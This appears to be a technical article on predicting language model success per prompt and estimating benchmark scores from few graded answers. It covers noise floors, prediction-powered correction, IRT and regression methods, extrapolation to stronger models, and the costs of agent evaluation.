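The strongest language model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, answered 75% of the questions correctly. The best pairs of model and assessor had a fairly large predictably valid region when the required accuracy was 80%. The region shrank sharply at 90% and was close to zero for every pair above 95%. An assessor of this quality can filter out some likely failures, but it can't make the model safe for work that tolerates few errors.

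On BIG-Bench Hard, the regions were smaller and calibration was much worse. The best pairs also differed from those on MMLU-Pro, so ranking first on familiar questions is weak evidence that an assessor will be reliable on unfamiliar ones.

Newer assessors have higher AUCs. For example, Zhou and colleagues report an average of 0.84 for demand ratings on familiar tasks. But their test prompts came from 20 benchmarks that vary widely in difficulty, which makes the prompts easier to rank than those within MMLU-Pro, so the improvement is smaller than the AUCs suggest.

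### Weak features or random answers

Pacchiardi and colleagues think their results on withheld datasets suggest that language models are inherently hard to predict, and give randomness in the answers as one possible reason. *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction* (2024) describes attempts to train separate models to predict a system's score on a task, and concludes that this is "very challenging". *PredictaBoard* cites a test in which people predicting GPT-4's successes barely beat random guessing.

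A poor prediction can mean that the answer was random, or only that the predictor lacked the right information. Running the model several times on each prompt helps to separate these. Suppose its chance of success on prompt $i$ is $p_i$ and the assessor predicts $h_i$. The expected squared error is

$$p_i(1-h_i)^2 + (1-p_i)h_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i) + (h_i-p_i)^2$$

The second term is zero if the assessor predicts $p_i$ exactly, but the first remains, so no predictor working before the run can have an expected Brier score below the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$.

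If four prompts have success chances of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, the floor is (0 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0) / 4, or 0.085. The average chance is 0.6, and predicting 0.6 for every prompt scores 0.24. An assessor can therefore improve on the average by at most 0.155, which is also the variance of the four chances. An assessor that scores 0.20 has achieved 0.04 of that improvement, or about a quarter. Most of its remaining avoidable error would then come from missing information.

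Wang studied this randomness using about 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When he grouped models by accuracy, the chances of answering individual questions correctly closely followed a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $1-a$, where $a$ is the average accuracy. Under this distribution, many questions have chances near 0 or 1, and fewer have chances in between. The floor is then $a(1-a)/2$, exactly half the score of always predicting $a$. A model with 70% accuracy would have a floor of about 0.105, compared with a score of 0.21 for always predicting 0.7.

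That figure is probably somewhat high for a single model, because Wang pooled the answers of several models in each group, and averaging over models pulls the chances of a correct answer towards the middle. His more accurate models also had more chances near 0 and 1, which lowers their floor. A model that guesses at random among ten options has a 10% chance on every question. Its floor equals the score of the constant prediction, so no assessor can do better than always predicting 10%.

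The paper's companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, lists two standard errors for each benchmark. $\text{SE}$ covers all the noise, and $\text{SE}_x$ covers only the noise from the choice of questions. For a benchmark with $N$ questions, the floor is $N(\text{SE}^2 - \text{SE}_x^2)$. With 500 questions and standard errors of 2.0% and 1.5%, for example, it would be 500 × (0.0004 − 0.000225), or about 0.09.

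Two runs of a model are also enough to estimate the floor. They disagree on prompt $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the floor is half the share of prompts on which they disagree. In the earlier repeated WikiFact runs, the grades differed about 8% of the time. If chance explains all of those differences, the floor was about 0.04. Averaging $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ from two runs would give only half the right value. With $K$ runs, multiplying by $K/(K-1)$ corrects this.

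The evidence suggests that weak features are a bigger cause than randomness. Pacchiardi and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which leaves little randomness. An assessor also does worse on the same prompts when their dataset is missing from its training data, and randomness can't explain this because the model's answers haven't changed. With the same language models and kind of classifier, demand ratings predicted results on left-out benchmarks far better than averaged word vectors did.

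If a model's chances of success on the prompts follow Wang's distribution and it gets half the prompts right, an assessor that predicted every chance exactly would have an AUC of about 0.91, so randomness doesn't limit AUCs to 0.7 either.

A model can be hard to predict even when the floor is near zero. At temperature 0, a model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may pick the same option every time. Each $p_i$ is then close to 0 or 1, but nothing in the question's text indicates which. Small changes in wording can also change the answer, and Zhou and colleagues note that this may happen even when the demand ratings stay the same. Grading errors add noise that the assessor can't predict.

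The claim that language models are inherently unpredictable therefore goes beyond the evidence. Testing it would take repeated runs on the withheld datasets to measure how far the best assessor is from the floor, and neither study by Pacchiardi and colleagues reports this. If the aim is to predict a model's usual success on a prompt rather than the result of a single attempt, one can grade the assessor against the average of $K$ runs, which divides the floor by $K$.

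### Faults and how to fix them

A high AUC may reflect only differences between datasets. Suppose a model gets 90% of the prompts right in one dataset and 30% in another of the same size. A predictor that gives 0.9 to every prompt in the first and 0.3 to every prompt in the second has a pooled AUC of 0.81, but its AUC within each dataset is 0.5. A large gap between the pooled AUC and the AUCs of the separate datasets is the sign of this problem.

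The remedy is to compute the measure within each dataset, average the results, and add the dataset's average success rate as another baseline. Pooling language models causes the same problem as pooling datasets. In its prediction contest, Stanford AIMS Lab computes the score separately for each pair of system and benchmark and weights all pairs equally, so large benchmarks can't dominate the result.

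An assessor can rank prompts well but be poorly calibrated, with an AUC well above 0.5 and a Winkler score near or below zero. Recalibration usually helps. It converts each prediction $h$ to $t = \ln(h/(1-h))$, replaces $t$ with $u + vt$, and converts back, with $u$ and $v$ chosen to fit some graded answers. With $u = 0$ and $v = 50$, the narrow predictor from the beginning, which gave 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure, would give about 0.88 and 0.12. The order of the prompts stays the same, so the AUC does too.

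This step should use the new model's graded answers to prompts outside its reference set, because the assessor may copy the reference grades from its input. A few dozen extra graded prompts are enough for a rough fit of two numbers.

Measuring calibration error reliably takes a large sample. AIMS sorts predictions into ten equal ranges, measures the gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers. It reports the result only as a diagnostic, partly because it is sensitive to sample size. If ten prompts in one range each have a true 50% chance of success, the observed success rate will differ from 50% by an average of 12 points by chance.

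The most dangerous fault is overconfidence on unfamiliar prompts. It shows up as predictions near 0 or 1 on a withheld dataset where the model's success rate is quite different. One remedy is to move the prediction towards the new model's average when the closest training prompt is not very similar, using validation datasets left out of training to choose how far. If the similarity is very low, it is safer to run the model and grade the answer.

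Confident errors can also occur on familiar prompts. *PredictaBoard* examines the mistakes of one of its best pairs, GPT-4o with a logistic regression assessor on OpenAI embeddings. Among the questions GPT-4o got wrong, those the assessor had rated most likely to be answered correctly were short, and many looked straightforward. Among those GPT-4o got right, the ones rated least likely were very long and often about law or engineering. One was about a shop owner who took more than $10,000 in cash from Detroit to Canada without reporting it, and the assessor gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of answering correctly.

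They attribute these errors to GPT-4o because the assessor's estimates seemed reasonable. But the assessor may also have treated length and subject as signs of difficulty. Adding a feature such as a demand rating might correct this. As with reference prompts, the answer key is the first thing to check when a strong model fails a short, easy-looking question.

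## Estimating a whole benchmark score

People who run a benchmark usually want its overall score rather than a prediction for each prompt. An assessor can estimate that score by predicting the model's chance of success on each prompt and averaging the predictions. For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 give 2.6 expected correct answers out of four, or an estimated score of 65%.

Averaging reduces errors that vary independently from prompt to prompt. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 prompts, and the gap between a prompt's grade and its prediction has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the gaps are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.4/√10,000, or 0.4 percentage points. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the predictions share. If every prediction is 5 percentage points too high, the estimated score will be too, however many prompts there are.

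Shared bias is common. An assessor trained on weaker models tends to underrate a stronger one on nearly every prompt, and changing the grader can shift many real grades in one direction. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) address the general problem, which also arises in fields such as astronomy and protein research. They warn that treating predictions as measurements generally gives biased results, and they offer a correction that works with any predictor.

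### Correcting the average with a graded sample

The correction requires running the new model on a random sample of the benchmark's prompts and grading the answers. The average error of the predictions on this sample is then an estimate of their average error on the whole benchmark. With $N$ prompts in the benchmark, $n$ prompts in the sample $C$, predictions $h_i$ and grades $z_i$, the corrected score is

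$$\hat S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}(z_i-h_i)$$

Suppose the predictions average 0.74 over the whole benchmark. On 100 random prompts they average 0.73, but the model gets 68 right. The predictions are 0.05 too high on the sample, so the corrected score is 0.74 − 0.05 = 0.69.

Rearranging the sum gives 0.68 + (0.74 − 0.73), which starts from the share of correct answers on the sample. The assessor rated the sampled prompts as slightly harder than the benchmark as a whole, so the estimate goes up by 0.01.

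To find the variance, write $r_i = z_i - h_i$ for the error on prompt $i$. The true score is the average grade, which equals the average prediction plus the average of $r_i$ over all $N$ prompts. The average prediction is known exactly, so the only uncertainty is in the average error. The average of $n$ randomly drawn errors is correct on average, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1} \approx \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}$$

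where $\sigma_r^2$, the residual variance, is the variance of the errors across prompts. The approximation holds when the sample is a small part of the benchmark. Nothing in the derivation assumes that the assessor is any good. Angelopoulos and colleagues use 1.96 standard errors on either side for a 95% interval. Their variance has an extra term because they treat the $N$ cases as a sample from a larger population, but a fixed benchmark doesn't need it.

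If a model has an accuracy of 0.70, its grades have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Its share of correct answers on 100 random prompts has a standard error of √(0.21/100), or 4.6 points. If the assessor's predictions leave a residual variance of 0.16, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.0 points on the same number of prompts, and would need only 76 prompts to match the original 4.6 points.

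That is a modest saving. The residual variance equals the assessor's Brier score on the benchmark minus the square of its average error, so the limits on the Brier score also limit the saving. Under the Beta distribution that Wang fitted to repeated answers, the lowest achievable Brier score for a model with 70% accuracy is about 0.105. Even a predictor that gave the exact chance of success on every prompt would then only halve the number of prompts needed.

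A bad assessor, such as one that is overconfident on unfamiliar prompts, can leave a residual variance above 0.21. The corrected estimate is still right on average but less precise than the plain share of correct answers. The usual remedy is to multiply all the predictions by a factor $\lambda$ before applying the formula. With the best factor, the variance is $(1-\rho^2)$ times that of the plain share, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and grades. A correlation of 0.49 gives the residual variance of 0.16 in the example. If the correlation is zero, the estimate is just the plain share. Estimating $\lambda$ from the same sample adds a slight bias.

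The correction replaces a bias of unknown size with a sampling error of known size. With 100 prompts, the uncorrected average would be more accurate if its bias were below about 4 points, but checking that requires grading some answers.

### Which prompts can serve as the sample

The reference results can't be used for the correction on a newly published benchmark, even though the new model's answers are already graded. The reference prompts come from older datasets, and the errors on them don't indicate the errors on the new benchmark. Using the reference results has two problems even when the reference set comes from the target benchmark.

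Hand-picked reference prompts can hide an assessor's bias because they are not a random sample. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's prompts are hard, and the assessor's predictions are 10 points too high on those and right on average on the rest. If the reference set contains only prompts of medium difficulty, the average error on it is about zero, so correcting for that error leaves the estimate 4 points too high. A random sample of 100 prompts would include about 40 hard ones and reveal most of the bias.

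Prompts can have unequal chances of selection if those chances are known. If hard prompts were twice as likely to be selected, each of their errors should count half as much. But choosing prompts by clustering, or picking those on which past models disagree most, gives most prompts no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for that.

The other problem, which affects random reference sets too, is that the assessor can copy the reference grades from its inputs. If it copies all of them, its errors on the reference set are zero, so the correction is also zero, however wrong the assessor is on other prompts. Angelopoulos and colleagues rule this out by requiring a predictor that is independent of the graded sample.

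The simplest precaution is to draw a separate random sample, but this can use up everything the assessor saves. Here are three ways to spend 200 runs on a model with 70% accuracy, assuming that the assessor leaves a residual variance of 0.16 with either size of reference set:

| Reference prompts | Random sample | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | Share correct | 3.2 points |
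| 100 | 100 | Corrected | 4.0 points |
| 30 | 170 | Corrected | 3.1 points |

With an even split, the assessor would need a residual variance of 0.105 just to match the plain share, and even a perfect predictor can't go below that value. A small reference set is therefore better, unless its results are already available from some other use.

A reference set drawn at random from the target benchmark can both supply an assessor's inputs and correct its estimate. The set is split into five groups, and five assessors are trained, each taking the results on a different four groups as inputs. Each assessor predicts the results on the whole benchmark, and its average prediction is corrected by its errors on the group it did not use. The final estimate is the mean of the five corrected averages. The assessors are small, so training five takes little compute.

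The correction also works without an assessor that uses reference results. On an established benchmark, $h_i$ can be the share of past models that solved prompt $i$. Every graded answer can then go into the random sample.

### Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and metabench

Where past models have answered every prompt in a benchmark, several methods predict a new model's score from those answers and ignore the text.

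*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) uses correlations between prompts. For many pairs of prompts, models that give the right answer to one a high probability tend to do the same for the other. The method computes this correlation for every pair of prompts across past models, then chooses a small set of prompts, the anchors, so that every other prompt correlates strongly with one of them. Each anchor gets a weight equal to the share of the benchmark it represents. If three anchors represent 50%, 30% and 20% of the prompts, and a new model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, its estimated score is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67.

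The tests used six language classification tasks and 87 combinations of a model and a prompting method. Vivek and colleagues used ten combinations as past models and ranked the other 77 using between 1 and 30 anchors. On average, the anchors put about 81% of pairs of combinations in the right order, compared with 76% for random prompts. The advantage levelled off towards 100 anchors, and random prompts could do better in large sets. The correlations also did not hold for some new models.

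One of their findings helps explain why text features are weak predictors. Among six MMLU subjects, high school physics and college physics shared the most vocabulary. Yet the questions that models answered most similarly to a high school physics question were often not college physics questions.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cluster prompts by their fitted IRT properties instead. Their estimator p-IRT uses the new model's real grades on the selected prompts and fills in the rest with predicted probabilities. A second estimator, gp-IRT, averages p-IRT with the weighted share of correct answers on the selected prompts. For a random set, the weight on the share is

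$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2/n + b^2}$$

where $b$ is the typical error of the IRT predictions on past models, and $\sigma^2/n$ is the sampling variance of the share. If $b$ is 3 points and the set has 100 prompts with a variance of 0.21, the share gets 30% of the weight and p-IRT gets 70%. Any bias in p-IRT therefore shrinks by only 30%, whereas the correction with a random sample removes it on average. And if the new model is unlike the past ones, $b$ will be too small and p-IRT will get too much weight.

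In early 2024, 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions were enough to estimate a model's score with an average error of about 2 points. In a random group of 99 test models, only one error exceeded 4 points. The method also worked when tested on the newest quarter of 395 leaderboard models. On 40 models specialised in areas such as biology or finance, clustering by past successes and failures became clearly less accurate, while the accuracy of clustering by IRT properties barely changed. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid increase in capabilities could cause extrapolation errors, and recommended updating the prompts and their fitted properties regularly.

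Another IRT method, metabench, keeps about 3% of the prompts from six benchmarks. It divides the range of past models' abilities into one interval per prompt to be chosen, and picks the most informative prompt for each. It then uses a sum of smooth curves to convert the new model's results into a score. It needs many past models to fit well.

### Random prompts and a regression

Much of the work in all three methods is selecting prompts. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested whether this work makes predictions more accurate. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks: six from HELM-Lite, seven from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, five older language-understanding tasks from the GLUE collection, and ImageNet, which tests image classifiers. Each benchmark had results from at least 83 models.

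The simplest new method draws a random set of prompts and fits a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to learn from past models how results on those prompts relate to the full score. Other methods search 10,000 random sets for the best one, use a penalty that gives most prompts zero weight (lasso), choose prompts and weights together, or fill in the result matrix from a few underlying factors (PCA).

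In the first test, a random three quarters of the models served as past models and the rest as new ones, so both groups covered the same range of scores. In the other test, the past models were the weakest half on each benchmark and the new models were the strongest 30%. These are the average errors in percentage points with 50, 100 and 200 prompts:

| Method | Same range, 50 | 100 | 200 | Stronger, 50 | 100 | 200 |
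|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, share correct | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, corrected | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Random set, ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| Prompts and weights chosen together | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
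| PCA | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points, weighted share | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

Within the same range, ridge regression on 50 random prompts beat every earlier method. Searching 10,000 sets of prompts improved the result by only 0.2 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from learning how results on the selected prompts relate to the full score, and little comes from choosing the prompts.

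Zhang and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that a plain random sample with twice as many prompts outperforms all the other methods, even within the same range. A random sample of 100 prompts had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for ridge regression on 50 prompts and 2.7 for the best of 10,000 sets. A random sample of 200 prompts was about as accurate as the best methods with 100.

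Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, show that selection can still help if it suits the regression. They use an existing procedure called mRMR ("minimum redundancy maximum relevance"), which starts with the prompt whose results give the most information about past models' full scores. It then repeatedly adds the prompt with the highest ratio of information about the full score to information shared with the prompts already chosen. In the earlier example with six candidates, R3 and R4 had identical columns, so choosing R3 counts heavily against R4.

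They also replace ridge regression with kernel ridge regression, which can use products of pairs of results as well as single results. Solving two particular prompts may indicate more or less than the sum of what each indicates alone, and a plain linear regression can't represent that.

With 30 past models and a tenth of each benchmark's prompts, mRMR with kernel ridge regression had an average error of 1.5 points across seven leaderboard benchmarks, compared with 1.9 for gp-IRT, 2.8 for a random sample and 3.8 for Anchor Points. A tenth of some benchmarks is still a lot of prompts, about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. With very few past models, mRMR can't reliably identify the informative prompts, so Bowyer and colleagues favour gp-IRT, which has lower errors in that case.

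### When the new model is stronger than the past ones

The right half of the table from Zhang and colleagues shows results for stronger new models. For these models, the error of ridge regression on 50 prompts rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points, and quadrupling the number of prompts barely reduced it. The plain random sample was unaffected because it doesn't use past models.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the past models average 50%, and the regression in effect predicts

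$$0.50 + 0.6 \times (\text{share correct} - 0.50)$$

The factor of 0.6 is sensible for models similar to the past ones, because part of any difference from the average is luck in which prompts were drawn. If a model's true score is 55% and it gets 55% of the sample right, the prediction is 53%, which is close. If its true score is 90% and it gets 90% right, the prediction is 74%, which is 16 points too low. Using more prompts reduces the luck but doesn't add past models with high scores. Prompts that no past model solved, like R2 in the earlier example, don't help either.

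The IRT methods lost less. A higher ability still raises their predicted probability of a correct answer on every prompt, and gp-IRT also includes the share of correct answers. But both IRT methods did worse on average than the plain random sample.

Only the corrected estimate remained better than the random sample, on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues call it augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), and their formula is algebraically equivalent to the corrected score above. For each new model, a ridge regression predicts its result on a prompt from past models' results on that prompt. The regression is trained on the same 50 graded answers used to correct its predictions, so the independence condition doesn't hold exactly, but the error still goes to zero as the sample grows.

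With stronger new models, the correction reduced the error of the random sample only slightly, by 13% with 50 prompts and 2% with 200. The correction did better on large benchmarks. On ImageNet, which has 50,000 images, the correction with 50 images had a lower average error than a plain sample of 100 when both errors were scaled by how much each model's results vary.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to a lack of similarity between new and past models. They measure similarity by how often two models are both right or both wrong on a prompt, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each 80% accurate would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of prompts. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For almost every method, errors were larger on new models that were less similar to the past ones. This included the corrected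 estimate, because its regression predicts unusual models less well. Only the plain sample's errors were unrelated to similarity.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test on stronger models with 30 past models and a tenth of each benchmark, and added a milder version in which the past models came from the weakest 70%. The new models were again the strongest 30%. These are the average errors in percentage points:

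| Method | Same range | Past models from weakest 70% | Past models from weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Random sample, share correct | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Random sample, corrected | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A random sample beat every method except the corrected estimate, and the gap between those two was within the margin of error. The method that did best when new models were in the same range as the past models did worst here. It uses prompts of medium difficulty for the past models, so a much stronger model solves nearly all of them. With past models from the weakest half, it also put about 24% of pairs of new models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the random sample.

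Prediction error increased far less when a model came from an unfamiliar maker than when it was stronger than the models used for fitting. When Bowyer and colleagues withheld whole model families, such as all of Meta's or all of Google's, the error of mRMR with kernel ridge regression stayed at 1.5 points. The withheld families covered much the same range of scores as the other models.

This also helps to reconcile these results with the good ones that tinyBenchmarks and DISCO reported on newer models. Newer models are not necessarily stronger, since public leaderboards keep receiving small models and variants of existing ones, many of which probably score no higher than the best older models. The harder test is more relevant when a laboratory evaluates its next flagship model, though the gap will often be smaller than in these experiments.

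Neither study included an assessor that predicts from prompt features, but such an assessor has the same weakness. Its classifier also learned from past models, so the uncorrected average of its predictions will probably be too low for a much stronger model.

### Predicting from scores on other benchmarks

One can also estimate a model's benchmark score from its published scores on other benchmarks, without running any prompts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks in a table with 23.3% of its cells filled. In the parts of the table with no gaps, two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models. The first is general capability, and the second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search by agents.

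Their method, BenchPress, predicts each missing score from an overall level, adjustments for the model and the benchmark, and a term built from two factors. Its median error was 4.6 points when half of each model's known scores were hidden. This is about the standard error when estimating the accuracy of a model from 100 random prompts, if its true accuracy is 70%.

They also tested it on 27 models, making predictions only from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 21 scores, ten of them known, the median is the smallest error among the eleven predicted scores.

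The public scores come from different test settings, and many come from the models' own developers. BenchPress therefore predicts the score that would probably be published, which may differ from the result of a controlled test. Like other matrix completion methods, it can't predict scores on a new benchmark.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether past models have answered the benchmark's prompts, and on whether the new model's score lies within their range:

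| | Within the range of past models | Stronger, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Past answers exist** | Ridge regression on a random set, or mRMR with kernel ridge regression if there are about 30 or more past models | Random sample, corrected with past models' results |
| **No past answers** | Random sample, corrected with an assessor's predictions | The same, or the plain share correct if the assessor's errors vary as much as the grades |

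When past models' answers are available, the sample can show whether the new model is within their range. If the best past model solved 62 of the 100 sampled prompts and the new one solves 81, the new model is almost certainly outside that range. When this is unclear beforehand, a random set is safer because the same 100 answers can be used for both the regression and the corrected estimate. If the regression gives 70% and the corrected estimate gives 80% with a standard error of 3.5 points, the regression is probably extrapolating, and the corrected estimate is the one to report. A set chosen by mRMR doesn't allow this check because it isn't random.

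## What is saved and when a full run is still needed

A generic assessor replaces most of a new model's answers with predictions, but it takes many answers from other models to build. These are the costs on HELM-Lite, using the sizes from the study by Pacchiardi and colleagues:

| Cost | When it arises | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Past models' graded answers | Once, unless they are already on record | 46,000 answers |
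| Prompt features | Once per prompt | 4,285 embeddings |
| Training | Once, and again when the records change | One small classifier |
| Reference results | For every new model | 100 answers |
| Checks on other prompts | From time to time | For example, 100 answers |

The 18 training models each answer 2,400 prompts, which accounts for 43,200 of the 46,000 answers. The four validation models add 2,400 answers on the 600 validation prompts and 400 on the reference set.

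Embeddings and training cost little compared with this, although demand ratings can cost more than the answers they replace. Grading adds to the cost of each answer. For PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers, Hugging Face puts the cost of grading at $66 per paper, even with a fairly cheap model as the judge.

### The break-even point

The choice between a specific and a generic assessor should depend only on remaining costs, not on money already spent on past answers. A specific assessor needs 3,000 answers from each new model for training and validation, while the generic one needs 100. If the past models' answers are already public, the generic assessor saves 2,900 answers on the first new model.

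If someone has to buy the past answers, the saving has to cover 46,000 answers first. Since 46,000 / 2,900 is 15.9, the generic assessor pays off at the 16th new model. The same sum for both collections gives:

| | HELM-Lite | KindsOfReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Past answers to buy | 46,000 | 178,836 |
| Answers per new model, specific assessor | 3,000 | 26,270 |
| Answers per new model, generic assessor | 100 | 100 |
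| Pays off at new model number | 16 | 7 |

On KindsOfReasoning, the generic assessor starts to save answers after fewer new models because it needs answers from only ten past models, compared with 22. A specific assessor needs at least as many answers from a new model as the generic one needs from a past model, so the saving starts somewhat before the number of new models reaches the number of past ones. The figure of 7 overstates the generic assessor's advantage, though. Specific assessors did almost as well on most splits of KindsOfReasoning with 3,000 training prompts, so there is little reason to collect 26,270 answers.

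The count also leaves out differences in cost between answers. If the past models are small and cost a tenth as much per answer as the new ones, the 46,000 past answers cost as much as 4,600 new ones, and the savings cover the assessor's cost with the second new model.

Checking each new model with 100 extra graded answers moves the break-even on HELM-Lite only from the 16th model to the 17th. Keeping the records up to date takes more answers. If every fifth new model answers all 3,000 prompts and joins the past models, the average new model needs 680 answers instead of 100, and the break-even moves to the 20th.

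### Compared with running the test prompts

A specific assessor is an odd choice for predicting a model's results on HELM-Lite's 1,285 test prompts. Training the assessor takes more than twice as many model answers as running the model on those prompts, and running the model gives true results instead of estimates.

The generic assessor saves 1,185 answers per new model if the past records already exist. If they have to be collected first, it needs fewer answers in total than full runs only from the 39th new model on, or from the 17th on KindsOfReasoning. If only the score matters, 100 random test prompts give a rough estimate without past records or a classifier.

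The assessor is more useful when running and grading every prompt is impossible, as with a product's future queries. It can then use the same 100 reference answers to predict the result for every query.

### What an answer costs in 2026

For short questions, the saving is often too small to justify the time spent building an assessor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). A question of 500 tokens with an answer of 50 costs less than a cent, so running all 1,285 test prompts would cost about $10.

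Reasoning makes answers much more expensive. At its highest effort, Astra used an average of 27,000 output tokens per task on the company's Intelligence Index. Those tokens cost $1.35, out of a total of $3.26 per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score and cost $7.63 per task. On the company's index of coding agents, Astra cost $7.09 per task.

Agents are expensive because each step requires at least one call to the model. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list the price of a full run on five benchmarks in June 2026, with one agent program and three models (Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro):

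| Benchmark | Tasks | Full run | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715–935 | $1.43–1.87 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $460–810 | $0.92–1.62 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $64–674 | $1.19–12.48 |
| GAIA | 165 | $122–1,305 | $0.74–7.91 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641–2,270 | $1.24–4.39 |

The range across all models is wider. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from $0.08 to $32 per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software. These figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where running one agent on eight of the benchmarks costs a median of about $800. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times to measure reliability would raise the leaderboard's original cost to about $320,000.

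Published costs need checking before they are used in a break-even calculation. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated the leaderboard's costs from token records and found that one run listed at $489.29 should have been $41.76. The discount for text the provider had already stored was mishandled.

Generating 46,000 answers at $3 per task would cost $138,000, so an assessor for agent tasks is realistic only if the records already exist, which makes sharing them more valuable. Hugging Face complains that laboratories, academics and auditors pay separately for much the same runs, then publish only a total score.

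On agent benchmarks, each avoided task saves dollars instead of fractions of a cent, but there are fewer tasks to avoid. Several of these benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks, so a reference set of 100 would be larger than the whole benchmark. Even with 30 reference tasks, a new model would still have to run more than half of a 50-task benchmark. The savings are larger on SWE-bench Verified, where running 30 tasks would cost roughly $43 to $56, compared with $715 to $935 for the full benchmark. But Pacchiardi and colleagues tested their assessor only on prompts with a single answer, so its accuracy on agent tasks is unknown.

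Records are also harder to reuse for agents, because results depend on the program around the model. Ndzomga predicted agents' scores from a subset of tasks. The predictions explained up to 90% of the variation in scores with one agent left out at a time, but at most 65% with all agents that used the same program left out. The predicted ranking of the agents stayed much more accurate. Ndzomga therefore suggests ranking new agents using only tasks that 30 to 70% of past agents solved, which removes 44 to 70% of the tasks. For static benchmarks, Hugging Face reports reductions of 100 to 200 times.

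Another way to save is to shorten each run. EarlyEval trains two small classifiers on records of other agents' runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. It stops a run as soon as either prediction is confident enough. In one example, an agent made the only necessary edit at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45. On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs early, removed 26% of all steps, and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 points. EarlyEval still needs part of each run, but it could be combined with an assessor that chooses which tasks to start.

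### Skipping prompts that will probably fail

Predicting success on the next prompt helps someone decide whether to run an expensive model on it, which a benchmark score doesn't do. If a correct answer is worth $V$, a run costs $C$ and the assessor's predicted probability of success is $h$, the run is worthwhile when $hV > C$. If a run costs $3 and a correct answer is worth $20, one would skip prompts with a predicted chance of success below 15%.

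Zhou and colleagues tried this in 2022 in *Reject Before You Run*, with about 24,600 data-wrangling results from GPT-3 models. They skipped every prompt to which their assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success:

| | GPT-3 was wrong | GPT-3 was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 5,114 | 226 |
| Run | 6,004 | 13,481 |

Skipping removed about 22% of the runs and 46% of the failures. It saved about 24 runs for each correct answer lost, so it was worthwhile if a correct answer was worth less than 24 runs. The assessor needed about 1,450 numeric comparisons per prompt, which is negligible next to a GPT-3 run.

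The same table shows that 4.2% of the skipped prompts would have succeeded, although the assessor had given each one less than a 1% chance of success. The rule $hV > C$ therefore needs recalibrated predictions, especially at low probabilities.

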